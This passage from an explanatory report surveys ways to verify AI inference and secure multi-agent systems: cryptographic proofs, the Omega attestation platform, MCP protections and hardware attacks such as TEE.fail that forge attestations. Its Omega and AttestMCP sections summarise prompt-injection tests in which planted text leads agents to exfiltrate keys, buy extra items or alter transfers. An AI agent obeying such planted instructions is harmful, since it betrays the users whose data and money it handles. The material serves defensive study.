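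This is now practical for much larger models than it was thought to be in December 2025. Grigor and colleagues then considered it practical only for models about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, and estimated that proving took 100 to 10,000 times as long as the computation itself. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a system whose proofs hide the model's weights. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve proves the execution of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens a second on one H100.

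Proving is still slow. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what a fast server needs to read the same prompt. By default, each proof checks only one output token, but an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of a reply and the rule for choosing each one. It proved 4,096 tokens through the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. Across its tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so the current version suits models whose weights are already public.

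Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because the usual rounded decimals don't give exactly repeatable results. The proof applies to what users receive only if the provider serves that version. In Sable's test of one model, the whole-number version's top choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions in a text. However, for two other models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

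Checking random samples of the computation takes less work than checking all of it. Song's FlashProve-Next samples the computation as the provider ran it, including rounding. At its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. This setting can detect a provider that uses a cheaper model for the whole reply, but not one that cheats on only a few tokens. Stricter settings need more samples and time. Even with sampling, proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

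### Running the model again

The simplest way to verify a computation is to have somebody else repeat it and compare the results, but two honest runs of a language model often produce different results. Computers round decimals, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of such sums on a model server depends partly on how many other requests arrive at the same time. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token is then generated from the changed text. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs on the same input matched the first run token for token.

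Special routines can keep the order of the sums constant. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that one set of these routines slowed matrix multiplication, which is most of a model's work, by about 20 percent and gave identical results only on the same type of chip. *Vosti* (2026) describes a complete server built to give identical results however it groups or splits its requests. With a fixed set-up like this, an auditor needs only one extra run and an exact comparison of the results.

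However, the auditor also needs the weights and the full input, so if Alder asked an outside firm to repeat Birch's work, that firm would see Birch's recipes. Verde, a scheme Song describes, compares several copies of the computation and needs at least one honest participant. Its repeatable arithmetic slowed models by 58 to 98 percent.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Cost in the tests above | Who sees private data |
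|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The platform's maker and the reviewed code | 25 to 38 percent more time | The program in the TEE and any service it calls |
| Web Proof | The notary and the remote service | 16 to 77 percent more time at first, later 2 to 8 times the total | The host and the remote service |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Roughly 40 to 90 times the computation | The provider, if the proof is zero-knowledge |
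| Repeated execution | Whoever repeats the work | At least one more full run | Everyone who repeats the work |

The label checks are much easier to repeat than the model's work, because ordinary code gives the same result every time. Alder can rerun its own checks, but it would need Birch's private records to rerun Birch's, so an attestation is more practical for Birch's checks.

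## Omega: attestation across a group of agents

Proof-of-Guardrail attests one program, but an agent's behaviour usually depends on several parts, often from different companies. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one protected machine. Omega attests the parts that shape the agents' behaviour and checks every call they make to a tool or to another agent.

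### Two agents and the companies behind them

In the Omega paper's example, a company uses two agents to check financial compliance. A compliance analyst agent receives sensitive employee data and writes summaries. When it needs more documents, it asks a document-retrieval agent, which searches the company's own systems, a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations.

The company wrote the analyst's code, but an outside provider supplies the language model. The company has adjusted that model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for the task. Both agents run on a cloud operator's computers. The company would learn little from a hash of the analyst's code, because the same code with a different adapter might overlook fraud.

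Each agent could run in its own confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory so that the cloud operator can't read it. But these machines took about 18 seconds to start in the researchers' tests, which used AMD processors that allow only about 500 of them per server. The encryption also doesn't cover the memory of the GPU, the chip that runs the model. The attestation covers the machine as a whole, so a verifier can't tell which model or adapter it contains.

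### Three privilege levels in one machine

Omega puts all the agents in one confidential virtual machine and divides it with an AMD feature called privilege levels. Software at a lower level can't reach memory reserved for a higher one.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Trusted monitor | Checks the other software at start-up and decides which memory each level may use |
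| 1 | Platform and orchestrator | Start the agents, check their calls, and handle storage, the network and the GPU |
| 2 (lowest) | Agents and language model | Carry out the tasks |

The processor has too few levels to give each agent its own, so all agents run at level 2, and the platform gives each one a separate memory space. Agents can access the network and the disk only through the platform, so they can't bypass its checks.

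The language model runs on an Nvidia H100 in a mode that protects the GPU's memory. The platform verifies the GPU's attestation and then encrypts everything that passes between the processor and the GPU.

Alder and Birch could use this design to run both agents on a machine rented from a cloud company that neither firm trusts. They would still have to trust AMD, Nvidia and Omega's own code.

### One rule and one message

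The orchestrator compares each call with a policy. The agent's supplier writes the policy as a template, and users fill in details such as the approved servers. This rule, slightly simplified, lets a shopping agent buy one item:

endpointIs(*s*) ∧ isInList(*s*, approved servers) ∧ functionIs("buy_item") ∧ numCalls("buy_item") ≤ 1

The symbol ∧ means "and". The call must go to a server *s* on the approved list and use the function for buying, and the agent may use that function only once. In one test attack, the researchers planted text claiming that guitars always come in pairs. This may lead the model to try to buy two, but the orchestrator rejects the second purchase.

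Suppose that the analyst needs an employee's travel records:

1. The analyst's model writes a request to the retrieval agent, and the analyst's code hands it to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator reads the recipient, the function and the arguments, and checks them against the policy. It does this in memory that the agents can't read or change.
3. If the policy allows the request, the orchestrator passes it to the retrieval agent through shared memory. Otherwise, the analyst receives an error message and can try another plan.
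4. The orchestrator records the request and its decision in a log.
5. If the retrieval agent then calls the fraud-scoring service, the orchestrator checks that call too. The service is outside the machine, so the platform sends the call over the network.

Omega concentrates on calls to tools and other agents because a bad plan does no harm until an agent acts on it.

Omega's rules cover where a call goes, what it does and how often it is made, but not where its data came from. FIDES could label an employee's salary as private and keep that label on any summary that used it. An Omega rule that allows messages to the fraud-scoring service would let the salary through, unless someone had also written a check on the message's text. Bodea and colleagues suggest that Omega could include information-flow control as an extra layer.

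### Differential attestation

Measuring every part for every request would take too long. In the tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the language model 15.6 seconds and an agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting a request and its result took only about 0.2 seconds. Omega therefore measures the parts that stay the same once and reuses their hashes, which the researchers call differential attestation. It works in four stages:

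1. Start-up. The processor measures the trusted monitor. The monitor checks each piece of software that loads after it and stops the start-up if a hash is wrong. The platform then verifies the GPU.
2. First contact. The user sends a nonce. Omega returns a report signed by the hardware, containing the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key. The user checks the report and uses the key to set up an encrypted connection.
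3. First use of an application. Omega fetches the agents' code, model, adapters and policy from a registry, measures each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
4. Each request. The user sends a task, a policy and a new nonce. When the agents have finished, Omega measures the task, the user's policy and the result. It puts these hashes into a report with the nonce and the saved hashes.

The key's hash in the first report prevents a relay attack, as the certificate's hash does in AEGIS. The final report lets the company check that the summary came from the expected model and adapter under the expected policy.

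The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and attacks. They assumed an attacker who can read, change and drop any message on the network. Tamarin proved that if the final report verifies, a genuine Omega machine computed the result with the required components, and the attacker learned neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works and that the connection to the registry is secure. It covers the protocol's design, not the prototype's code.

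### A log that exposes rollback

Omega stores the agents' long-term memory on a disk that the cloud operator controls. Encryption stops the operator from reading the entries and reveals any change to them. But the operator could replace the whole memory log with yesterday's copy, which is genuine and decrypts correctly. An agent would then lose its record of everything it had done since, and might pay an invoice twice. Restoring an old snapshot can help an owner remove poisoned entries, but it is an attack when the operator does it secretly.

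To detect missing entries, Omega numbers each entry using a protected counter that can only go up. If the counter has reached 240 but the newest entry on the disk is number 212, the software detects that the last 28 entries are missing.

Omega also logs what the agents do, including their calls and the orchestrator's decisions, and returns the relevant part of the log with each result. An auditor can use the attestation to confirm that the log came from a genuine Omega machine.

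### How fast the prototype ran

Omega's prototype didn't yet have the privilege levels, and the researchers tested it without the start-up checks. From a separate measurement, they estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 percent to the time a task takes. The speed results are probably close to those of the full design, but the tests don't show that the barrier between agents and orchestrator holds.

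Starting an agent took about 0.1 seconds, 181 times faster than starting a confidential virtual machine for it. Many idle agents together used less than a tenth of the memory. Messages between two agents arrived three to seven times faster because they went through shared memory instead of a network connection. (In their introduction, the researchers claim an improvement of more than tenfold, which these measurements don't support.)

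On realistic web tasks, each step took 5 to 20 percent less time with Omega than with separate confidential machines. It took 36 percent longer on average than with ordinary containers, which isolate programs without protecting them from the cloud operator. In a simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 servers, the slowest 1 percent of requests waited at least 38 seconds to start when each agent had its own confidential machine, about 20 times as long as with Omega.

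### Attacks that the rules stopped

To test the policies, Bodea and colleagues adapted *MCPSecBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on MCP systems. They wrote their own attacks in five categories and used mock tools that reported whether an attack had worked. The agent used GPT OSS 120B. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | Example | Without rules | With rules |
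|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Email the user's secret keys to a stranger | 99.5 | 0 |
| Repeated call | Buy a second guitar | 90 | 0 |
| Forbidden file | Read a file that the agent's instructions rule out | 100 | 0 |
| Privilege escalation | Reveal the user's login details | 99.5 | 0 |
| Altered task | Add 1,000 to the amount of a transfer | 100 | 0, if the user refuses |

As in the FIDES tests, the researchers knew the attacks when they set up the defence, so a company might do worse. The rule only requires the user to confirm the altered transfer, so a user who approves it without reading would lose the money.

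Blocking an attack also didn't always let the agent complete the user's task. Without an attack, the model made the correct tool call for 99 percent of requests. With a planted instruction in its context, the rate fell to 71.2 percent, and the policies raised it to only 81 percent. For a small DeepSeek model, the rate fell from 76 to 18.3 percent, and the policies raised it to 27.3 percent. An attacker who can't steal the keys may still be able to stop the agent from doing its job. The checks added about 40 milliseconds per call, compared with 1.67 seconds for a reply from the model.

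Bodea and colleagues left impersonated tool servers and poisoned tools out of their evaluation because they consider Omega's design sufficient to prevent both. Forough and colleagues nevertheless cite the evaluation as showing that tool servers are trivial to impersonate without attestation.

Attestation works well against impersonation but is weaker against poisoned tools. *MCPSecBench* requires every message to arrive unaltered from an authorised sender and each tool's output to be harmless given the original request. Attestation can't check whether the output is harmless, because a tool whose code has the expected hash can still return a planted instruction.

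### What Omega assumes

Omega assumes that a validated component behaves as measured, and it doesn't defend against a later compromise. The researchers list attestation as the defence against a model with a hidden backdoor, but attestation helps only if the expected model is clean.

Omega's threat model also excludes denial of service, side channels and physical attacks. Omega therefore doesn't prevent the cloud operator from switching the machine off. A side channel reveals secrets indirectly, for example through response times. Omega's model service processes requests from several agents together, so one agent's work may affect how long another waits, which could matter for rival firms that share a machine. A physical attack that forged the hardware's signature would undermine every report Omega produces.

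### Three systems that protect single links

AttestMCP, BlockA2A and CAEC each cover a smaller part of the problem.

AttestMCP secures the connection between an agent and its tools. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, examined the MCP specification of December 2024 and found three weaknesses:

- A tool server can claim any ability, and the agent's software can't verify the claim.
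- A server can send the model a prompt that looks as if the user had written it.
- When an agent uses several servers, text from one can trigger a call to another.

AttestMCP requires each server to have a signed certificate that lists its capabilities, issued by an authority that a platform company runs. Every message carries a timestamp, a nonce and a keyed hash, so the receiver can reject forged and replayed messages. Prompts from servers carry a source label, and the user must approve data flows between servers.

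Maloyan and Namiot tried 847 attack scenarios on three models from 2024. On average, attacks succeeded 26.4 percent of the time when the agent called its tools directly, 52.8 percent through MCP and 12.4 percent with AttestMCP. Most of the attacks that still succeeded with AttestMCP used text planted in content that a legitimate server had fetched, which they say no protocol can prevent.

The success rate of attacks that spread from one server to another fell from 61.3 to 8.7 percent. That result may be too favourable, because a separate comparison gives the same 8.7 percent for a ban on all flows between servers, under which agents completed only 61.8 percent of their tasks. With AttestMCP's default, which is to ask the user instead, 31.7 percent of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4 percent of tasks.

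BlockA2A is for agents whose owners have no common authority to vouch for them. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlockA2A*, use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly and nobody can rewrite alone. Alder's agent would publish a document with its public key and permissions, and record the document's hash on the ledger. When Birch's agent received a signed request, it would look up the hash and confirm that the identity was still valid. It would then fetch the document and make three checks:

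- The document has the recorded hash.
- The signature on the request matches the public key.
- The permissions cover the request.

The ledger also holds hashes of what the agents exchanged. Alder and Birch keep separate logs, so a shared record could settle a dispute about what one agent sent the other. Most critical security operations took less than a second, but a team with some of the same researchers has since dropped the blockchain. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that it caused delays, charged fees and required all participants to share one ledger.

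CAEC lets two confidential machines on the same device share a region of memory after each has attested the other. According to Forough and colleagues, sharing data this way can take up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than passing it encrypted through ordinary memory. Two machines can also share one copy of a language model, which reduced total memory use by 16.6 to 28.3 percent. CAEC needs Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. AMD's processors encrypt each confidential machine with its own key, so two of them can't share protected memory without changes to the hardware. Omega doesn't need to share memory between machines because it keeps its agents in one confidential machine.

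*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses CAEC to run an agent on a personal device, with the agent, its model and the outside apps it uses each in their own confidential machine. Each supplier starts its machine with a public program, verifies the attestation and only then sends its secret prompts or weights. The setup added less than 5.15 percent to the running time. The researchers used a prototype board because no commercial chip supports the Arm design yet, and they too exclude physical attacks and side channels. For firms that distrust each other, AgenTEE provides a stronger barrier than Omega, where only the platform's software separates one agent from another.

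Forough and colleagues rate the systems against their nine security goals:

| Goal | Omega | AttestMCP | CAEC | BlockA2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep inputs secret | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keep the model secret | Yes | No | No | No |
| Run the expected code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keep memory secret | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Protect tool calls from tampering | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Confirm who sent a message | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
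| Record provenance | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reject old or repeated data | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Resist side channels | Partly | No | No | No |

In these ratings, Omega gets partial credit for side channels, although its threat model excludes them. Forough and colleagues also describe AttestMCP as TEE-backed, but its certificates come from ordinary certificate authorities. A certificate doesn't stop the operator of a server's machine from changing the software on it. They describe BlockA2A as a TEE combined with a blockchain, but its three layers are identities, a ledger and automated access rules, none of which requires a TEE.

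A company can't get a "yes" in every row by combining the four systems. None of them fully prevents the reuse of old data, and CAEC doesn't run on the AMD hardware that Omega uses.

### Why trust does not pass along a chain

Attestation normally involves two parties. Suppose Alder's agent verifies Birch's agent, which verifies an agent at a testing laboratory. Alder then has direct evidence only about Birch. Birch could forward the laboratory's report, but the nonce in it came from Birch, so Alder can't tell how old the report is. To verify the laboratory's agent itself, Alder would have to send its own nonce down the chain and know the expected hash of every program along the way.

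Forough and colleagues point out that Alder's trust in the laboratory would also depend on what Birch checked and whether Birch had authority to check it for Alder. They know of no complete method that covers code, provenance, freshness, revocation and the limits of delegation. Omega avoids much of this difficulty when all the agents run in one machine, because a single orchestrator sees every call between them, but the difficulty returns when an agent calls another machine.

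Even a perfect record of the code at every hop would not show that the agents did what the user wanted. Suppose a manager asks the compliance analyst whether an employee's travel claims broke the rules. The analyst asks the retrieval agent for everything about that employee, and the retrieval agent sends the full file, including medical leave, to the fraud-scoring service. If the policy allows both calls, every attestation is valid and the log is complete, but the manager never meant to send medical records to another company. The manager's intention is expressed only in the original request, which each model rewords when it passes the task on.

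Permissions that can only shrink would limit the damage. In InterSAGE, each party in a chain can pass on only permissions that it has itself. If *P*₀ is what the manager allows and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are what the successive agents may do, then

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ …

Software can check this from signed credentials without interpreting any request. If the manager's permission covered only travel records, the retrieval agent couldn't obtain the medical ones, however the analyst worded its request. InterSAGE is a proposal whose designers haven't yet published tests.

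Shrinking a permission helps little if it was too broad to begin with, as it may well be when it is granted to an agent rather than for a single task. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, notes that version 1.0.1 of the A2A specification deliberately leaves open what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. To fill this gap, AGNTCY proposes combining verified identities with permissions for single tasks, but so far it offers only the identities.

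A task permission might read "travel records of this employee, until Friday", and software could check it at every hop. But a person or model would first have to derive the permission from the manager's request, and if they wrote "all records" by mistake, every later check would accept the medical file.

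## TEE.fail: attestations forged with stolen hardware keys

When Alder checks an attestation from Birch's machine, it verifies a signature that only a genuine, protected processor should be able to produce. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in *TEE.fail* that they could produce valid signatures without that protection. They extracted the secret attestation key from an Intel server that had every security update.

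The TEE.fail attack used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, to observe data passing along the memory bus. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Whoever operates the server has both this control and the physical access needed to install the interposer.

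Intel sells two TEEs for servers, SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP, which Omega uses, also protects whole virtual machines. TEE.fail affects all three, but the researchers stole attestation keys only from Intel's two.

### Identical data, identical ciphertext

A TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor for memory, so an observer on the bus sees only ciphertext. In current servers, the ciphertext *C* depends on three things:

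*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *P*)

*K* is a secret key inside the processor, *a* is the address in memory and *P* is the data. The encryption is deterministic, so if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times.

An observer who can't decrypt anything can still recognise repeated ciphertexts. If an address always holds either "yes" or "no", only two ciphertexts appear there, and the observer needs just one known case to tell which is which. A cryptographic key has too many possible values to identify this way, but software works through it in short pieces that each have only a few possible values. Chuang and colleagues recovered the attestation key by observing a single signature.

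Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers encrypted memory using a value that changed with every write, so repeated data looked different each time. But it could protect only 512 MB of memory, and cloud servers need up to a terabyte. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel has since discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The newer encryption is built into the processor's circuits, and Intel has indicated that no software update can change it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected.

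### What a stolen key can sign

Intel certifies one key for each machine, and that key is used to certify the keys that sign individual reports. Anyone who steals the machine's key can therefore create new signing keys and sign reports with any contents, on any computer. The researchers signed a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents release data only to peers with a valid attestation. An impostor could run an unprotected program and write a report containing the measurement Alder expects, Alder's nonce and the hash of the impostor's connection certificate. The report would pass the checks used in Proof-of-Guardrail, AEGIS and Omega. Alder would then send its repair records to a program whose owner can read them, and could not rely on any promise to enforce its labels.

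A stranger could buy a server of the same type as Birch's, extract that server's key and pose as a trusted agent. Alder can keep strangers out by also requiring a signature from Birch's own key, but that doesn't help if Birch itself is cheating.

The forgery also undermines the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs, although the researchers didn't steal a key from one. They presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, together with a forged Intel report. Two applications, a notebook for running code and a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's check while running with no TEE protection.

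An interposer can also expose an application's secrets directly. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted a program's signing key from a confidential virtual machine, despite a new AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the cloud's management software. They didn't obtain AMD's attestation key. Sakurai explains that forging reports this way works on SGX and TDX because their attestation keys are in main memory. An attacker could therefore use TEE.fail to read secrets from an Omega machine, but not to forge its hardware report.

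### From WireTap to Mior

TEE.fail followed two related attacks on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and researchers published several more attacks in 2026.

| Attack | Reported | Access needed | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Interposer on DDR4, under $1,000 | Stole an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Interposer on DDR4, under €50 | Read and changed SGX memory; also defeated SEV-SNP |
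| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Interposer on DDR5, under $1,000 | Stole an Intel attestation key valid for SGX and TDX; read secrets on AMD |
| Extraction of AMD's key seed | May 2026 | Software only | Stole the secret behind attestation keys on EPYC Milan |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Interposer on DDR5, $159 in parts | Forged TDX measurements; also affects SGX and SEV-SNP |
| Mior | November 2026 | Software only | Changed memory and forged reports on SEV-SNP |
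| Skyfall | November 2026 | Software only | Read data from SEV-SNP machines |

WireTap is the closest to the case of Alder and Birch. Secret Network is a blockchain that runs contracts on private data, and its nodes share secrets only with other attested nodes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join its test network, and the other nodes, following their rules correctly, sent them the "consensus seed", a secret shared by the trusted nodes. Stealing the signing key behind the forgery took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an employee of Ritual, a firm building a blockchain with TEEs. Researchers later used TEE.fail to obtain the network's master key another way, by taking a private key directly from a node's protected memory.

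Battering RAM interferes with the memory bus, whereas WireTap and TEE.fail only observe it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, notes that it still works despite the software fixes Intel and AMD issued after an earlier attack, BadRAM.

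*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) attacks newer DDR5 memory. Server TEEs don't check freshness, so the processor can't tell whether encrypted data is the latest version. The attack uses an interposer to drop chosen writes, and the processor goes on using the old data. This resembles an operator restoring yesterday's memory log, which Omega detects with a counter, but the processor has no such counter for its working memory.

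On TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's genuine software then signed the false measurement, so the researchers didn't need to steal a key. Intel's stricter memory mode, cryptographic integrity, helps against Battering RAM and prevents DDRop from reading another customer's machine, but it doesn't prevent the forged measurement.

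The Mior attack requires no physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes how the cloud's management software can interfere while an AMD processor is setting up its protections. The software can then read and change a customer's confidential virtual machine, or forge valid attestation reports. This breaks the assumption in Omega's security proof that AMD's attestation works. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can read protected data left in the processor's cache. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported both attacks in November.

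### When the operator is the adversary

Intel and AMD don't dispute the physical attacks, but they say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel (2025) said in response to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against changed or replayed data. Intel had published these limits in 2021, and it took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

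Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", since cloud companies sell them as protection from the companies themselves. Rob Stubbs, a reader, replied in the comments that the main benefits of enclaves are protecting data from malicious code on the same machine and attesting which code is running.

If Alder and Birch both rent machines from a large cloud company, the chipmakers' position is fairly reasonable. The company has little interest in their pump records, and an attacker would have to carry an interposer past guards and biometric locks. But once someone is inside, the attack takes only three minutes according to Schneier, or about 15 according to the Ritual assessment. De Meulemeester and colleagues say attackers could reach the hardware through insiders at the data centre, tampering during delivery, or access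 compelled by governments.

If Birch runs its agent on a server in its own building, the operator is also the party that might misuse Alder's records. Intel and AMD's threat models don't cover an owner who opens the server, which is the main threat in this arrangement. The attestation can still help if Birch is honest and somebody else has broken into its software.

Open networks have the same problem, because anyone can join with a machine at home. Approving operators doesn't solve it if one is dishonest. BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, admits only approved operators. Chuang and colleagues showed on a test version of BuilderNet that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

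### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation shows which code is running but not where. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses the term "Proof of Cloud" for a cryptographic proof that the attesting hardware is in a facility run by a known provider.

Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, shows how this can work. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears either in its attestation or in the certificates used to verify it. The method has three steps:

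1. The company that runs the data centre signs a certificate for the identifier of each processor it owns.
2. Alder's software verifies Birch's attestation in the usual way and reads the processor's identifier.
3. The software checks that the company has certified that identifier and hasn't withdrawn the certificate.

This works even against some stolen keys, because Intel's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from. If an attacker extracts a key from a server at home, no cloud company will have certified that server. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

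Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements use the same basic method, but only for Intel processors. AMD can issue cloud providers attestation keys that identify them. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), from researchers at Flashbots and other groups, links the attestation to a separate security chip and checks the management software. Reading that chip, or a software version of it, takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

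According to the Ritual assessment, Amazon and Microsoft signed attestations that identified their own clouds in the first half of 2026. Google published the firmware for its confidential machines but didn't sign a statement that a particular machine was in its data centres, so someone could run the same firmware at home and produce an attestation that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

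Location matters for encrypted connections too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested connections like those in AEGIS and Omega. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented a client from verifying one server and then encrypting its data for another. Sakurai argues that if the attestation includes the connection's certificate, the attacker also needs a private key from inside the TEE or the key that signs attestations. Sakurai expects leaking either key to require physical access, which a proof of location would make harder. But this argument excludes software flaws that are still unknown, as Mior was until this year.

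Proof of Cloud also depends on the provider's honesty and records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data-centre operator could take a certified machine out of the building. The machine would keep passing the check until its certificate expired or the provider updated its list. An insider who extracted a key inside the building could also forge reports elsewhere that appeared to come from that machine.

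One reader of the Ritual assessment asked whether it meant that TEEs don't work and people should just trust the cloud companies. The writer replied that large providers already keep attackers from getting physical access to their machines, but conceded that governments could still compel access. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach take a middle position, trusting the provider to guard the building but treating its management software as hostile. Mior and Skyfall attack from that software, so a proof of location doesn't stop them.

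### Admission lists, revocation and new hardware

The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop accepting every machine with a valid attestation. According to the Ritual assessment, every network that published a response either already had further entry controls or added them. Secret Network, for example, now lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join automatically but requires approval for others. Alder and Birch can easily keep a list of approved processors because there are only two firms. The list would exclude strangers, but Birch could still physically open its own approved server. It would be safer to put both agents in a data centre that neither firm controls.

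The chipmaker can revoke a key once someone discovers it was stolen, but the theft may go unnoticed because a forged report looks genuine. Sakurai adds that getting the chipmaker to revoke a key can take time, and that a company can withdraw its own certificate sooner. Revocation also can't recover data that Alder has already sent, and the repaired machine is still vulnerable to the same physical attack.

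Revocation is even harder if the attacker has the secret seed from which an AMD processor derives its attestation keys. A firmware update produces a new key, but an attacker with the seed can derive that key too, so a report showing the latest firmware no longer proves that the machine has it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the seed from EPYC Milan processors.

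A lasting fix for TEE.fail would need encryption that produces a different ciphertext on every write, and a lasting fix for DDRop would need a check that data is current. Both are hard to provide for terabytes of memory without slowing the server. In the meantime, software can add a changing counter to sensitive data so that ciphertexts don't repeat, though this wouldn't stop DDRop. The counter takes up half of each encrypted block in one proposal, which a reader quotes under Schneier's post. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open hardware that regenerates its key from tiny variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The programme for the signing chip alone will take four years.

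Spreading the work over several operators makes false results easier to detect but the data harder to keep secret. If three companies run the same label checks on the same data, one honest company is enough to expose a forged answer. But each company that holds the customer list gives thieves another place to steal it from. The Ritual assessment suggests splitting secret data cryptographically so that no single machine holds all of it, though this adds delay and network traffic.

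## Secure aggregation: adding up numbers that nobody may see

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of many parties' numbers. It works by splitting secrets among the participants and needs no protected hardware, so a stolen attestation key doesn't break it. Researchers at Google designed the version that many later systems build on. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) introduced it, and *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) gave a fuller account with security proofs.

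### Masks that cancel

Suppose two other pump makers, Cedar and Elm, also buy Birch's seals. Birch wants to know how many pumps leaked last month at the three companies in total. Alder had 5 leaks, Cedar 7 and Elm 11, but none of them wants Birch or a rival to learn its figure.

Each pair of pump makers agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. Alder and Cedar agree on 20, Alder and Elm on 35, and Cedar and Elm on 50. One firm in each pair adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it. The agents calculate modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100, so −74 becomes 26.

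| Firm | Leaks | Calculation | Number sent to Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 | 5 + 20 + 35 | 60 |
| Cedar | 7 | 7 − 20 + 50 | 37 |
| Elm | 11 | 11 − 35 − 50 | 26 |

Birch's server adds 60, 37 and 26 and gets 123, which is 23 modulo 100. Each mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel and 23 is the true total. (The total has to be below 100, or the server would get only its last two digits.)

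The server sees only the masked numbers, which are consistent with any three figures that add up to 23. For example, the firms would have sent exactly the same messages if they had 20, 2 and 1 leaks and masks of 20, 20 and 55. If the masks are truly random, the server cannot tell the two cases apart, however much computing power it has.

### From one number to a whole model

The same method works for long lists of numbers, and Bonawitz and colleagues wanted it for federated learning. A round of federated learning has four steps:

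1. The server sends the current model to the parties.
2. Each party trains the model on its own records.
3. Each party sends back an update, *x*, which lists the changes to the model's numbers.
4. The server averages the updates of all *N* parties and adds the result to the model: new model = old model + (*x*₁ + … + *x*_N) / *N*.

The records stay in-house, but an update can still reveal what is in them. Bonawitz and colleagues use the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Such a model commonly has at least one number per word that changes only if the user has typed that word, so the server could read the user's recent vocabulary from the update. Similarly, if the pump makers' model had a number for each batch of seals, Alder's update would show which batches Alder had bought. The server needs only the sum of the updates, which shows that somebody typed a word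 but not who.

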